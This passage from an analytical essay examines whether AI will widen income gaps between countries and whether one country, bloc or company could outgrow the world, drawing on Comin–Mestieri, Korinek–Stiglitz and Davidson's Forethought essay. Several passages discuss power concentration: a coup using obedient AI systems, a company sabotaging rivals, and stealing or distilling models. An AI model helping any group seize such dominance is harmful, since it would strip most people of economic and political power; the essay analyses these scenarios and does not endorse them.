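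In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) distinguished when a technology arrived in a country from how intensively the country used it. They traced 25 technologies, from the spinning machines of 1779 to the internet, across 139 countries. When they plotted the spread of a technology, such as the number of telephone lines relative to the size of the economy, the curves had much the same shape in every country. A country's curve was further to the right if the technology arrived later, and lower if the country used it less intensively once it had arrived.

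Newer technologies spread to countries much sooner after their invention. On average, a technology reached a country 42 years after it was invented, but the delay averaged 130 years for spinning machines and 6 for the internet, and it shrank faster outside the West. But non-Western countries used these technologies only about 47 percent as intensively as Western ones on average, and this gap was larger for newer inventions.

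Comin and Mestieri then put these trends into a growth model to see how much of the divergence it would reproduce. Western income per person was 1.9 times the non-Western level in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, so the gap widened almost fourfold. In the simulation, the gap widened by a factor of 2.95, about three quarters of the actual increase.

Their estimates also allow a check on the lag formula. Around 1820, technologies reached non-Western countries about 42 years later than Western ones. Comin and Mestieri assume that the growth rate made possible by new technology rose from 0.2 percent to 2 percent a year with the Industrial Revolution. A constant lag should therefore widen the gap by a factor of e^(0.018 × 42.5), or 2.15. When they held both lags and intensity at their initial levels, the simulated gap widened by a factor of 2.1 by 2000. Their model contains the same mechanism as the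 formula, so the match is not independent evidence, but it shows that a delay could plausibly have doubled the gap, though not quadrupled it.

In the twentieth century, shorter adoption lags should have narrowed the income gap between countries. If intensity of use had stayed at its pre-industrial level, relative incomes in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820. Incomes diverged because poorer countries used successive technologies less and less intensively relative to the West. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why, which leaves a major uncertainty in any forecast about AI.

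Latham-Proença based the ten-year lag for AI on this work. Slow adopters got personal computers and the internet about 6 years after fast ones, and mobile phones about 8 years after. The rest of the ten years allows for less intensive use. That allowance may be too small, because poorer countries' shortfall in intensity has historically behaved more like a permanent handicap than a few years of delay. A chatbot's availability in Benin on the day of its release is weak evidence of how many Beninese factories and offices will use it.

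### AI exposure and adoption by country

Many developing countries have grown faster than rich ones over the past 25 years, according to the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*. The paper asks whether AI could bring a second Great Divergence, but it does not really answer the question because it leaves AGI out of its analysis. Convergence with rich countries has been uneven. From 2016 to 2024, income per person grew by 5.3 percent a year in China and 1.9 percent in the United States, but fell by 0.3 percent a year in sub-Saharan Africa, according to World Bank data that Latham-Proença cites.

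So far, richer countries have more work that AI could speed up, and their people use AI more. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) scores 141 countries on their exposure to AI by combining employment figures with estimates of how much of each occupation's work AI could do or transform. The scores range from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. The share of jobs in office and knowledge work explains 91 percent of the variation. That share is 61 percent in the United States, 14 percent in India and 5 percent in Mozambique.

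These scores predict actual use fairly well. Countries that score 0.10 higher tend to use Anthropic's Claude about 12 times as much per working-age person, and their generative AI adoption rate in Microsoft's data tends to be 19 percentage points higher. This does not prove that the mix of jobs drives adoption, because countries with more office work are also richer and have better internet connections. Murugan and colleagues lacked detailed data for China, an important gap for questions about the balance of power.

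They also gave each occupation the same score in every country. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) drops that assumption, using a language model to judge whether existing technology could economically take over a meaningful part of each of 18,797 tasks in each of 124 economies. In low-income countries, 43 percent of the tasks count as open to automation by American standards but not under local conditions, compared with 7 percent in high-income countries.

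A language model's judgements are weak evidence on their own, but Garg and colleagues checked them against surveys of firms. Their country-specific scores improved predictions of firms' technology use in 11 of 12 countries and of reported AI use in 19 of 23, always for countries they had left out when fitting the models. The share of automatable tasks ranged from 3.3 percent in South Sudan to 61.6 percent in China.

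China's rank in estimated gains from AI depends on whether the estimate counts robots. In *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and other IMF economists simulated the effects of AI on the world economy and found only middling gains for China. They scaled each region's productivity gain by its exposure to AI, its preparedness (infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation) and its access to the technology. China scored well on preparedness, but they measured exposure by occupation, and factory jobs score low. They note that China's machines and robots may benefit more from AI than this measure implies.

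| | GDP gain after ten years, high case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

The American gain is twice that of low-income countries, but both are small. World output rises by nearly 4 percent in the high case, so the American share at market exchange rates would increase by only about a third of a percentage point over the decade. Halving the productivity gains of poorer countries, to represent restricted access to chips and data, lowers their output by about one more percentage point. Raising each country's preparedness to that of the best in its group narrows the differences but does not remove them.

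Cerutti and colleagues and Latham-Proença agree on the direction of the effect but differ enormously on its size. As with the growth forecasts, most of the difference comes from whether they assume people remain necessary. Cerutti and colleagues do, and they also assume that AI raises American productivity by at most 4.3 percent over ten years, so their simulation cannot show how far incomes would diverge under full automation.

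### Losing the low-wage route to development

The lag model leaves out trade and assumes that a country keeps growing as before until it automates. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that automation abroad could make such a country poorer in the meantime. Many developing countries rely on exports produced by cheap labour. If machines elsewhere do the same work, the price of those exports falls, and the countries can buy fewer imports with them.

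Their basic model has world output depend on capital and labour:

*Y* = *K*^α × *L*^(1 − α)

Workers receive the fraction 1 − α of output, and a labour-saving invention raises α. Suppose that the world has 300 units of capital and 100 workers, and that 20 of the workers live in a country that owns no capital. If α rises from 0.3 to 0.4, world output rises from 139 to 155, but the average wage falls from 0.97 to 0.93. The country's income falls from 19.5 to 18.6, and its share of world output falls from 14 to 12 percent. Those who gain could easily compensate the country, but no government or institution has the power to make them do so.

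Wages in this model rise rather than fall if capital is plentiful enough relative to labour (more than about 4.2 units per worker when α is 0.3), because saving scarce labour then raises output by more than it reduces the workers' share. Over time, higher profits also lead people to accumulate more capital, which pushes wages up again. Korinek and Stiglitz show that workers can nevertheless lose permanently if land or natural resources are scarce. In the extreme case where machines substitute perfectly for people, all the long-run gains go to the owners of natural resources, which would favour some poor countries with large mineral deposits over richer ones with none.

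Korinek and Stiglitz also worry that AI could halt or reverse the past half-century's convergence between poorer and richer countries. East Asian economies grew during that time by exporting manufactured goods made with cheap labour. If robots can sew shirts and assemble phones for less than the lowest wage, countries that have not yet industrialised can no longer grow this way. Korinek and Stiglitz think China has changed enough to be among the winners.

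The argument depends on how well robots do physical work. If AI automates office work but not factory, farm or construction work, rich countries will still want goods made by people, and Latham-Proença accepts that poorer countries with many young workers could then specialise in making them. Korinek and Stiglitz also accept that some inventions raise the demand for labour. For instance, an AI diagnostic tool might let a nurse do work that used to need a doctor. Neither possibility would help much under full automation.

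### The case for faster catch-up

Technology now reaches poor countries much sooner than it used to. Comin (2016) observed that mobile phones and the internet reached developed and developing countries only a few years apart. Some countries have also skipped a stage in adopting technology. Kenya, for example, had few bank branches outside its cities when the M-Pesa payment system let people send and save money by phone. Cerutti and colleagues credit M-Pesa with reaching rural customers more quickly and widely than banks could, and with improving the country's mobile networks.

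AI could remove some of the obstacles to adoption. A firm that cannot find chemical engineers or experienced managers might get much of their expertise from a language model, although it would still need the chemical plant. Enormous profits from automation should also bring investment sooner, since the technologies behind historical lags were far less profitable. Latham-Proença takes this objection seriously but points out that high returns do little for a country held back by power cuts or a shortage of foreign currency. If machines are scarce, sellers may send them first to countries where wages are high and buyers can pay more.

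Poor countries could even grow faster than rich ones after a boom, as standard growth theory predicts for countries with little capital. Latham-Proença regards this as the best outcome but thinks it would require growth to come mainly from ideas, which anyone can copy, rather than from machines, which are owned and must be shipped. This view seems too pessimistic if machines can build more machines, because a country would then need to import only the first few. In Binder's simple model, a far smaller investment delayed the doubling of output by only about seven years, which also suggests the view is too pessimistic.

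But if factories double every year, a country that starts seven years after an otherwise identical one would have 1/128 as many. It could shorten the delay by buying machines on credit, though rivalry between governments may stop the countries that make them from selling.

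## Whether one country or bloc could outgrow the rest of the world

A country that automates late falls behind because the leader started earlier. A larger gap could open even between countries that automate on the same day, if bigger economies grow faster because of their size. Tom Davidson examined this possibility in a 2025 essay for Forethought. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. Davidson asked whether a country could gain one through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

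The argument has six premises:

1. Under full automation, growth accelerates.
2. A country's growth rate depends on the size of its own economy, or of its bloc (a group of countries that trade and share technology among themselves and can exclude others).
3. One country or bloc produces more than half of world output when this growth begins, or soon afterwards.
4. That country or bloc can afford to stop trading with the others, or to trade only on terms that preserve its lead.
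5. The others cannot copy its technology fast enough to keep up.
6. The leading group does not split.

If all six premises hold, the leader's share of world output rises towards 100 percent. Davidson calls the argument speculative and deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. Davidson most doubts the premise that other countries would fail to copy the technology. If that premise is false, the argument could fail even if the other five hold.

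### Growth in proportion to size

Davidson illustrates the argument with an equation for accelerating growth:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

Here *Y*(*t*) is output after *t* years, *Y*₀ is initial output and *k* is a constant shared by every country. The equation describes an economy whose growth rate at any moment is *k* times its current output, so an economy twice the size of another grows twice as fast.

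If two economies that do not trade with each other have outputs of 60 and 40, and each grows at a yearly rate of *k* times its output, with *k* equal to 0.001, then the larger starts out growing at 6 percent a year and the smaller at 4 percent.

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 6% | 40 | 4% | 60% |
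| 10 | 150 | 15% | 67 | 7% | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 60% | 100 | 10% | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 150% | 111 | 11% | 93% |

Both economies follow the same curve. The smaller one needs eight years and four months to grow from 40 to 60, so it stays that far behind the larger one in time. It falls further behind in output because growth speeds up and the same delay covers more of it, as with an adoption lag. In Davidson's version, a country 50 percent larger than another is 14 years ahead of it while both grow at 3 percent a year. If output eventually doubles every two years, those 14 years contain seven doublings, and the larger country's economy becomes 128 times as large as the smaller one's.

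The equation cannot hold indefinitely, because it gives the larger economy infinite output after 16 years and eight months. It would become unrealistic before then, since output would have to quadruple in the six months after year 16, and a new factory takes at least that long to build. At some point growth must reach a maximum rate, and that rate determines how far apart the two economies end up. With a delay of eight years and four months, the larger economy's share would settle at about 84 percent if growth could not exceed 20 percent a year, 92 percent if it could not exceed 30 percent, and 99.7 percent if output could double every year. The gap would start to close once growth slowed, unless the leader had used its advantage to take something lasting, such as resources in space.

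The equation also makes growth accelerate quickly. Each doubling of output doubles the growth rate, whereas the research estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu used implies a rise of about 25 percent per doubling. With that slower acceleration and the same initial growth rate of 6 percent, the larger economy would have 64 percent of output after 16 years instead of 93 percent, and 81 percent after 40 years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled, which puts the equation at the fast end of their range. The larger economy would still outgrow other countries, but they would have decades to respond.

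### Whether growth depends on a country's own size

In the past, small countries have grown about as fast as large ones. Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, estimated that the Danish economy was about a twenty-sixth the size of the British one in 1870. From then until 1913, Britain grew by 1.9 percent a year, Denmark by 2.7 percent and Switzerland by 2.6 percent. If growth rates had been proportional to national output, Denmark would have grown by less than 0.1 percent a year.

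World growth sped up as the world economy became larger, from 0.3 percent a year between 1500 and 1820 to 2.1 percent between 1870 and 1913. This is consistent with new ideas and machines raising growth and crossing borders fairly freely, so that a small country like Denmark benefited from the size of the whole industrial world. The premise that growth depends on a country's own size therefore applies to a country that has closed itself off, which a large country would have to choose to do.

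Trade can keep countries growing at similar rates even if no technology crosses borders. Acemoglu and Ventura (2002), in *The World Income Distribution*, modelled countries whose output is proportional to their capital, as in a fully automated economy. Without trade, thriftier or better-governed countries in the model grow faster forever. With trade, every country ends up growing at the same rate, and differences in thrift and policy affect only how rich each one is. A country that builds up capital faster than the others has to sell more of its exports, so their price falls. The lower price makes further investment less profitable at home and more profitable abroad. In national growth data, Acemoglu and Ventura found that when a country grew 1 percentage point faster because it was accumulating capital, the price of its exports relative to its imports fell by about 0.6 percentage points.

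This result offers only limited reassurance about a world of self-copying factories. It depends on countries specialising in different goods, and a country that could make everything for itself would not need to sell abroad. In the model, a country's productivity also does not rise with its output, so nothing offsets the fall in its export prices. The value of countries' output grows in step, but the quantity need not. A country making ten times as many robots as before might receive the same share of world income while owning most of the world's robots, which would matter a great deal in a war.

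### Trade and the half-of-output threshold

If countries that trade grow as a single unit, the largest bloc grows fastest, and the United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow everyone else by withdrawing from trade. With the same *k* as before, an isolated American economy with an output of 25 would start out growing at 2.5 percent a year, while a bloc of everyone else, with an output of 75, would start at 7.5 percent. After ten years the American share would fall to 10 percent. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest combined.

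The threshold of half of world output assumes that all the other countries form one bloc. If their 75 percent of output were split among 15 closed economies with 5 percent each, the American share would reach 53 percent after 30 years and 84 percent after 38. To outgrow the others, a country has to be larger than any rival bloc, and having more than half of world output guarantees this.

To unite, the rest of the world would only need to keep trading and sharing technology after the leader withdrew, even without a common government or good relations. This is a fairly modest requirement, since countries that distrust each other, like India and China, already trade. But a leader in AI could try to split these countries by offering its systems only to those that cut ties with its rivals. A government that expected its neighbours to accept would be tempted to accept first, because it would gain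 little from staying in the second-largest bloc if that bloc was shrinking.

Davidson doubts that the United States could get more than half of world output by bargaining with other countries one at a time. A country that would shrink to insignificance if talks failed is in a weak position to demand most of the gains, though this applies only if the other countries would keep trading among themselves without the United States. There is also an obvious fair deal, which is to divide the gains so that every country's share of world output stays the same. A century of trade has not given the United States a majority of world output.

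### Britain's eightfold rise

The United States would need its lead in AI to cause a jump in its share of world output to pass half, which Davidson finds quite plausible. The essay notes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar increase would take the United States from about 25 percent to about 70 percent.

Davidson applies the eightfold increase to the ratio between American output and everyone else's, because eight times the American share of 25 percent would be 200 percent. That ratio is now 1 to 3, and multiplying it by eight makes it 8 to 3, which would give the United States 73 percent of world output. The choice of measure makes little difference for Britain, because a small share and the corresponding ratio are almost equal. On Maddison's figures, Britain's share rose 7.9-fold between 1500 and 1870, and its ratio rose 8.6-fold.

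A bigger problem is that the eightfold rise took nearly four centuries. Davidson's footnote gives the period as 1500 to 1900, and more than half of the rise (in proportional terms) came before 1820. Britain's share was 1.1 percent in 1500, 2.9 percent in 1700, 5.2 percent in 1820 and 9.0 percent in 1870, after which it declined. Its odds rose 3.3-fold between 1700 and 1870, a period that more than covers the Industrial Revolution, and 1.8-fold between 1820 and 1870. Maddison warns that the figures before 1820 involve much more conjecture.

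| Starting share in 2025 | Odds × 8 | Odds × 3.3 (Britain, 1700–1870) | Odds × 1.8 (Britain, 1820–1870) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, market rates: 26.0% | 74% | 54% | 39% |
| United States, PPP: 14.6% | 58% | 36% | 24% |
| China, market rates: 16.6% | 61% | 40% | 26% |
| China, PPP: 19.6% | 66% | 45% | 31% |

With the eightfold figure, either country would get well past half on both measures. With the figure for 1700 to 1870, only the United States would pass half, and then only barely and at market exchange rates.

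Britain's experience may also understate how much one economy's share could grow. Its share of world population rose from 0.9 to 2.5 percent between 1500 and 1870, which accounts for about half of the proportional rise in its share of output. An economy that can build its workers could expand its labour force far faster than Britain's population grew. Settlement and immigration raised the population of the United States very quickly, and its share of world output rose from 1.8 percent in 1820 to 27.3 percent in 1950, a 20-fold increase in its output relative to the rest of the world's. The 70 percent figure is therefore conceivable, but Britain's history does not make it likely.

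No country in Maddison's benchmark years produced more than a third of world output. China came closest in modern times, with 32.9 percent in 1820, and its share had fallen to 4.5 percent by 1950. Its output was slightly larger in 1950 than in 1820, but the world's had risen almost eightfold. A country can lose most of its share of world output if its own output stagnates while others industrialise.

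### China and a bloc led by the United States

China's economy is smaller than that of the United States at market exchange rates but larger at purchasing power parity. Davidson thinks China could produce more than half of world output if it led in AI, particularly if building very advanced AI required a huge industrial expansion. In that case, the best measure of a country's starting size would be its capacity in the industries needed to build more machines, such as metals, machinery, construction and power. China generates more electricity than the United States and builds faster. If American firms had better AI and China had more factories to automate, it isn't obvious which economy would grow faster. Much would depend on whether China could obtain AI nearly as good, which it would need to automate those factories.

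A bloc is a more likely candidate than a single country because it may already produce more than half of world output. Davidson puts the American economy at about 25 percent of the world total, the European Union at 15, Japan at 4, Britain at 3, Canada at 2 and Australia at 1.5, which comes to just over half. The total exceeds half only at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity (PPP), the United States, the European Union and Japan together produce about 32 percent, and Britain, Canada and Australia are far too small to make up the difference.

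The bloc might not need half if it aimed to outgrow only China and countries close to it, while India, Brazil and others stayed outside both blocs. With *k* at 0.001, a closed bloc that started at 50 against a rival at 20 would grow from 71 percent of their combined output to 88 percent in 15 years. Davidson considers this the most probable form of the argument. In it, the United States and its allies extend their existing controls on AI chip exports to outgrow authoritarian states. A bloc led by China could try the same if China were ahead in AI.

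A group of countries has passed half of world output before. On Maddison's figures, Western Europe and four countries settled largely from it (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) produced 25 percent of the total in 1820, 54 percent in 1913 and 57 percent in 1950. As Japan and then China grew faster, the group's share fell to 45 percent by 2001 instead of rising toward 99 percent. These countries were never a single closed bloc, and several of them fought one another in two world wars, so their history doesn't rule out Davidson's scenario. But it suggests that holding a majority of world output does little to stop other countries from catching up if those countries' firms can still buy machines and learn how to use them.

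### The price of breaking with foreign suppliers

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries, including the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. If the United States cut itself off from foreign suppliers, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could produce more of the best chips.

Davidson accepts that a sudden decoupling would be very costly and supposes, for illustration, that it would cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader that began with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could also use the threat of decoupling to negotiate a deal that avoided the losses but preserved its lead, or it could decouple gradually, so that its output grew more slowly for a while but never fell.

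In the model, a country or bloc recovers from a break in trade much faster if the break comes later. Suppose that two sides with 60 and 40 percent of world output trade freely, so that they grow as one economy. If they separate when world output is 100 and each side's output falls to a third of its previous level, the larger side needs 33 years to get back to 60. If they wait nine years, when world output is 1,000, the larger side needs about three years and four months to return to its output before the break. In both cases, it has 71 percent of world output when it recovers. A leader considering only recovery time would therefore delay the break, but each extra year of trade would also give the others more time to learn how its machines work.

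The assumption that both sides lose the same proportion of their output matters much more than the size of the loss. If the larger side's output fell from 60 to 20 while the smaller side's fell from 40 to 20, the larger side would lose its lead. A leader in AI might lose more than the rest of the world if it controlled one irreplaceable input and the others controlled several, or less if its AI could quickly redesign production around the missing inputs. Davidson's threefold loss is a guess, and nobody can yet say which side would lose more.

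Even if breaking off trade cost a country little, it might not be politically possible. The government would have to stop its own companies from making sales that would enrich them and the country. Davidson points out that many Americans would also object to impoverishing friendly democracies in order to dominate them. Davidson therefore thinks a coordinated attempt by the United States alone is most likely after a coup by a small group that used obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy.

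### Whether the winners would turn on each other

A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world would set a dangerous precedent for its own members. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control one percent of world output. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. If bare majorities kept doing this, the bloc would shrink to two people after seven rounds. People who foresaw this might prefer not to form the first bloc.

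But foresight does not necessarily protect the minority. Two people are safe from each other, because neither is a majority. A group of three is unstable, because two can exclude the third. A group of four is stable, because three who excluded the fourth would then be an unstable group of three, and whichever of them expected to be excluded next would refuse to join. By the same reasoning, the stable groups have 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 members. So if 100 people are equally powerful and think ahead perfectly, 64 of them can exclude the other 36 and stop there, because each knows that any further split would probably lead to others they couldn't control.

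Real countries' economies differ greatly in size, which makes the danger greater for a dominant state's allies. In the bloc that Davidson describes, the United States would produce about half of the output. The United States and Canada together would produce more than half and could, in principle, outgrow Europe, Japan and Australia once China no longer mattered.

Davidson gives four reasons why the risk of a later split might not deter a country or bloc from trying to outgrow the rest of the world. Members might accept the risk, as people who plan coups do. They might use AI to make binding promises not to split. They might share an ideology, such as democracy, that gives no smaller group a reason to exclude the rest. And if the leader is a single country, its government can prevent half of its economy from breaking away. Davidson finds the last two strongest. The fourth is persuasive as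 long as the government remains in control, but shared ideology looks like weak protection for allies, given Washington's tariff threats against Denmark over Greenland.

### A small state with a head start

All of this assumes that countries begin rapid growth at about the same time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Davidson that timing could matter more than size. He argued that even a small country could outgrow the world if it was far enough ahead when AI began to improve itself rapidly. He thought a lead of years would certainly be enough, and a lead of months might be, provided that nobody attacked the country or cut off its trade.

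Kokotajlo gave the example of Israel having AI far better than any human expert six months before the United States did. Israel could sell software, medicines, films and consulting worldwide and spend the proceeds on minerals and machinery. By the time American firms were converting their first factories to make robots, Israeli firms would be producing advanced robots in large numbers. Kokotajlo conceded that the example was contrived, since the United States, with more than ten times as much computing power, would probably catch up quickly in AI itself.

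The argument depends on how fast machines could multiply. A country with 1 percent of the world's useful machinery would have to double its stock between six and seven times to match everyone else's combined, if theirs did not grow. To do that in six months, it would have to double its stock about once a month. If it doubled its stock every three months instead, it would have about 4 percent of the world's machinery after six months, while a country that started with 25 percent would have 57 percent. A six-month lead could therefore be decisive for the United States or China at growth rates that would give Israel little advantage.

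Davidson agreed that if a country acquired more than half of the world's useful capital during its head start, it could then outgrow the rest, but did not think anyone could know whether the number of machines would double in under three months so soon after the jump in AI. Binder's fastest estimate of the doubling time without new inventions was four to eight months. Kokotajlo thought there was a more than 5 percent but less than 50 percent chance that superintelligent AI could develop radically new manufacturing, such as self-copying nanoscale machines, in under three months. Davidson also put the chance above 5 percent.

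Existing companies are another obstacle. A leader would grow much faster with the help of firms like ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. These firms could demand a large part of the gains, or wait six months and make a deal with whoever came second. Kokotajlo expected the leader to get around them by buying them, hiring their staff, hacking them or outbidding them for their suppliers' output. Davidson replied that the firms keep their most valuable knowledge in people's heads and on machines with no internet connection, and that many years of suppliers' work went into ASML's own factories.

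Davidson also questioned why the gains would go to a country at all. An Israeli AI company would find many more customers and factories abroad than at home, so unless it merged with the state, most of the growth it caused would happen elsewhere. Israel would then outgrow the rest of the world only if the company alone did. Kokotajlo accepted that the example involved close cooperation between company and government, but thought a company might outgrow the world without it.

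### One company against the world

Davidson considers it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by being the first to automate AI research, and keep it by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging competitors. It would then control nearly all of the world's high-quality mental work, but it would still have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before a rival caught up.

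After that, it would fall further behind, because a rest of the world with equally good AI and more machines would build more machines in the next round, learn more from building them and improve faster. In Davidson's later rough model of the race, the company starts with about $250 billion of equipment, a six-month lead and machines that double in a month. Matching the $400 trillion that everyone else owns would take almost 11 doublings, or almost 11 months at a constant pace. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last, it would take nearly seven months, still longer than the lead. If each took 20 percent less, it would take four and a half months, and the company would catch up in time. Davidson would still bet against the company, though less confidently than when the essay first appeared.

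A company has one advantage over a country in that its managers can refuse any sale that would help competitors, whereas a government must restrain thousands of firms that want to sell. But the company would operate in some country, whose government would have strong security reasons to intervene long before the company owned half the world's machines. If the government took control of the company, it would gain the company's lead.

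## What spreads a lead to other countries and what makes it last

A country that leads in AI has to discover each new technique for itself, while countries behind it can often buy, copy or steal the result for much less. Of the objections to the idea that a leader could pull away, Davidson was least sure how to answer this one. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century by adopting existing technology, and Forethought expects the same forces to work against any country that tries to pull away after AGI. How far the leader gets ahead therefore depends on how quickly other countries get its AI and the machines that AI designs.

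### How technology leaves the country that developed it

AI spreads to other countries mostly through sales. A firm in Munich can pay to use an American company's model without having a copy of it, because the model runs on the seller's computers. The seller can cut off access, but by then the firm may have used the model to design products that compete with American ones. Some countries use AI more widely than the United States, which leads its development. In Microsoft's figures for the second half of 2025, cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore had some of the highest shares of people using generative AI, and the United States ranked 24th.

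Selling access to a model also lets rivals train on its answers. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to reproduce the replies. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot says its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to the model's design, and the newsletter Interconnects judged that distillation contributed relatively little at most. Z.ai may depend more on distillation. A person familiar with the company told reporters that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay its next flagship model.

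Developers that release open-weight models spread both the technology and most of the gains from it. Anyone can download and run such a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer cannot take the model back, and it cannot charge much for access because other companies can sell access to the same model. DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens (the units in which models process text) for one of its models while the cheapest outside provider charged $0.18, according to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*.

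An announcement can help rivals even when it leaves out the details. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it included a graph of how performance improved with more computing per answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Ideas also flow to the United States from China, which published more than 35 percent of the research in top journals as of 2022, more than the United States or the European Union.

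People carry knowledge that nobody has written down. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, emigrated to the United States in 1789 despite Britain's ban on skilled workers leaving, and built spinning machines there from memory. Today about 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32 percent for American ones, so a government that tried to keep its experts at home would be restricting people with good offers elsewhere.

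Countries can acquire foreign technology by spying on companies or by taking apart the products they sell. In 1944, American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East. Soviet engineers dismantled one and flew a copy in 1947. A three-year delay was tolerable at the growth rates of the time, but if output doubled every year, the economy of the country that made the original would grow eightfold in that time. Advanced chips are harder to copy than aircraft, because taking one apart reveals its layout but not the long series of steps used to make it.

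Full automation could close some of the channels through which a lead spreads to other countries. At present, thousands of employees know something about how the best models work, and any of them can change jobs, talk too freely or take a bribe. If AI systems did this research, a few dozen people might be enough to supervise it, and most discoveries might exist only as text and code inside one company's data centres. A defector would then have much less to offer. The company could also train its AI to refuse to help customers copy its inventions.

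Automation would make a single theft of an AI model worth far more, because the stolen model could do research itself. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A file of that size fits on a portable drive and takes about three and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model and would have to use it before it fell behind. Automating research therefore seems to protect methods better than models, and it does little to protect products once they are on sale.

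### The lag in late 2026

Open-weight models make diffusion fairly easy to measure, because anyone can test them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open model's score on a combined index of many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it will keep growing until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

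Open models lag further behind closed ones in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that the best open model in cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In May, Epoch AI had put the general lag at four months. The measured lag also depends on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are secret, but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the shorter lags probably understate the gap somewhat.

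These figures show that no country can expect to have a given level of publicly sold AI to itself for long. They don't cover models that companies keep for their own use, which could be months ahead of anything on sale. Not everyone who downloads a model can run it. Kimi K3's recommended set-up, for example, needs 64 or more AI chips.

Lags in models are also a poor guide to differences in output. Suppose that a lag in models delayed a country's whole economy by the same length of time, and that output doubled every year. A three-month lag would leave the follower's output 16 percent below that of an otherwise identical leader, and a seven-month lag would leave it a third below. The leader would have 54 or 60 percent of their combined output, which is a real advantage but not enough to make its rival irrelevant. The number of chips could matter much more than the lag, because a country with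 ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of the same model. The number of factories the AI can direct could also matter much more.

### Why production would start out spread across the world

Davidson expects most manufacturing to stay abroad even if the United States leads in AI, because most factories and workers are there. Diffusion would then be hard to stop, since each generation of robots would build the next in the same places, keeping production spread across the world. The US government could ban American companies from selling AI abroad, but they would lose most of their potential customers, perhaps to Chinese competitors.

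This reasoning is persuasive for the first generation of robots but weaker for later ones, because owners can choose where to put new machines. Suppose that a quarter of the world's machines are in the United States and machines everywhere double each year. If owners keep all the new machines in the countries that make them, the American share stays at a quarter. If they ship a fifth of the machines built abroad each year to the United States, the American share passes half in four years. Owners might move machines to get cheap energy or quick building permits, or because they fear expropriation.

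A factory's income can also go to a country other than the one where it stands. Suppose a factory in Bavaria sells $150 million worth of robots a year and buys $50 million worth of materials and parts, which leaves $100 million. It pays $10 million to its few German workers and a fee to an American company for the AI that runs it. Germany taxes the profit at 30 percent, roughly its present rate, and American shareholders receive the rest. This example leaves out wear on the machines and taxes on dividends.

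| Millions of dollars a year | Several AI companies compete | One AI company has a monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for the AI | 10 | 70 |
| Profit before tax | 80 | 20 |
| German tax on profit | 24 | 6 |
| Dividends to American shareholders | 56 | 14 |
| Total to Germany (wages and tax) | 34 | 16 |
| Total to the United States | 66 | 84 |
| Addition to German GDP | 90 | 30 |

The monopoly shifts measured output as well as income from Germany to the United States. Statisticians subtract imported services when they calculate a country's GDP, so the fee counts as American output. The factory makes the same robots as in the competitive case but adds only a third as much to German GDP. If the United States taxed the whole fee at its federal rate of 21 percent, its revenue would rise from about $2 million in the competitive case to $15 million under the monopoly, while Germany's would fall from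 $24 million to $6 million.

Ownership matters as much as competition. If Germans owned the shares, Germany would keep $90 million in the competitive case and $30 million under the monopoly. The German government could raise its tax on the profit or tax the fee, unless it expected the AI company or Washington to respond by cutting off the service.

### What chip export controls have achieved

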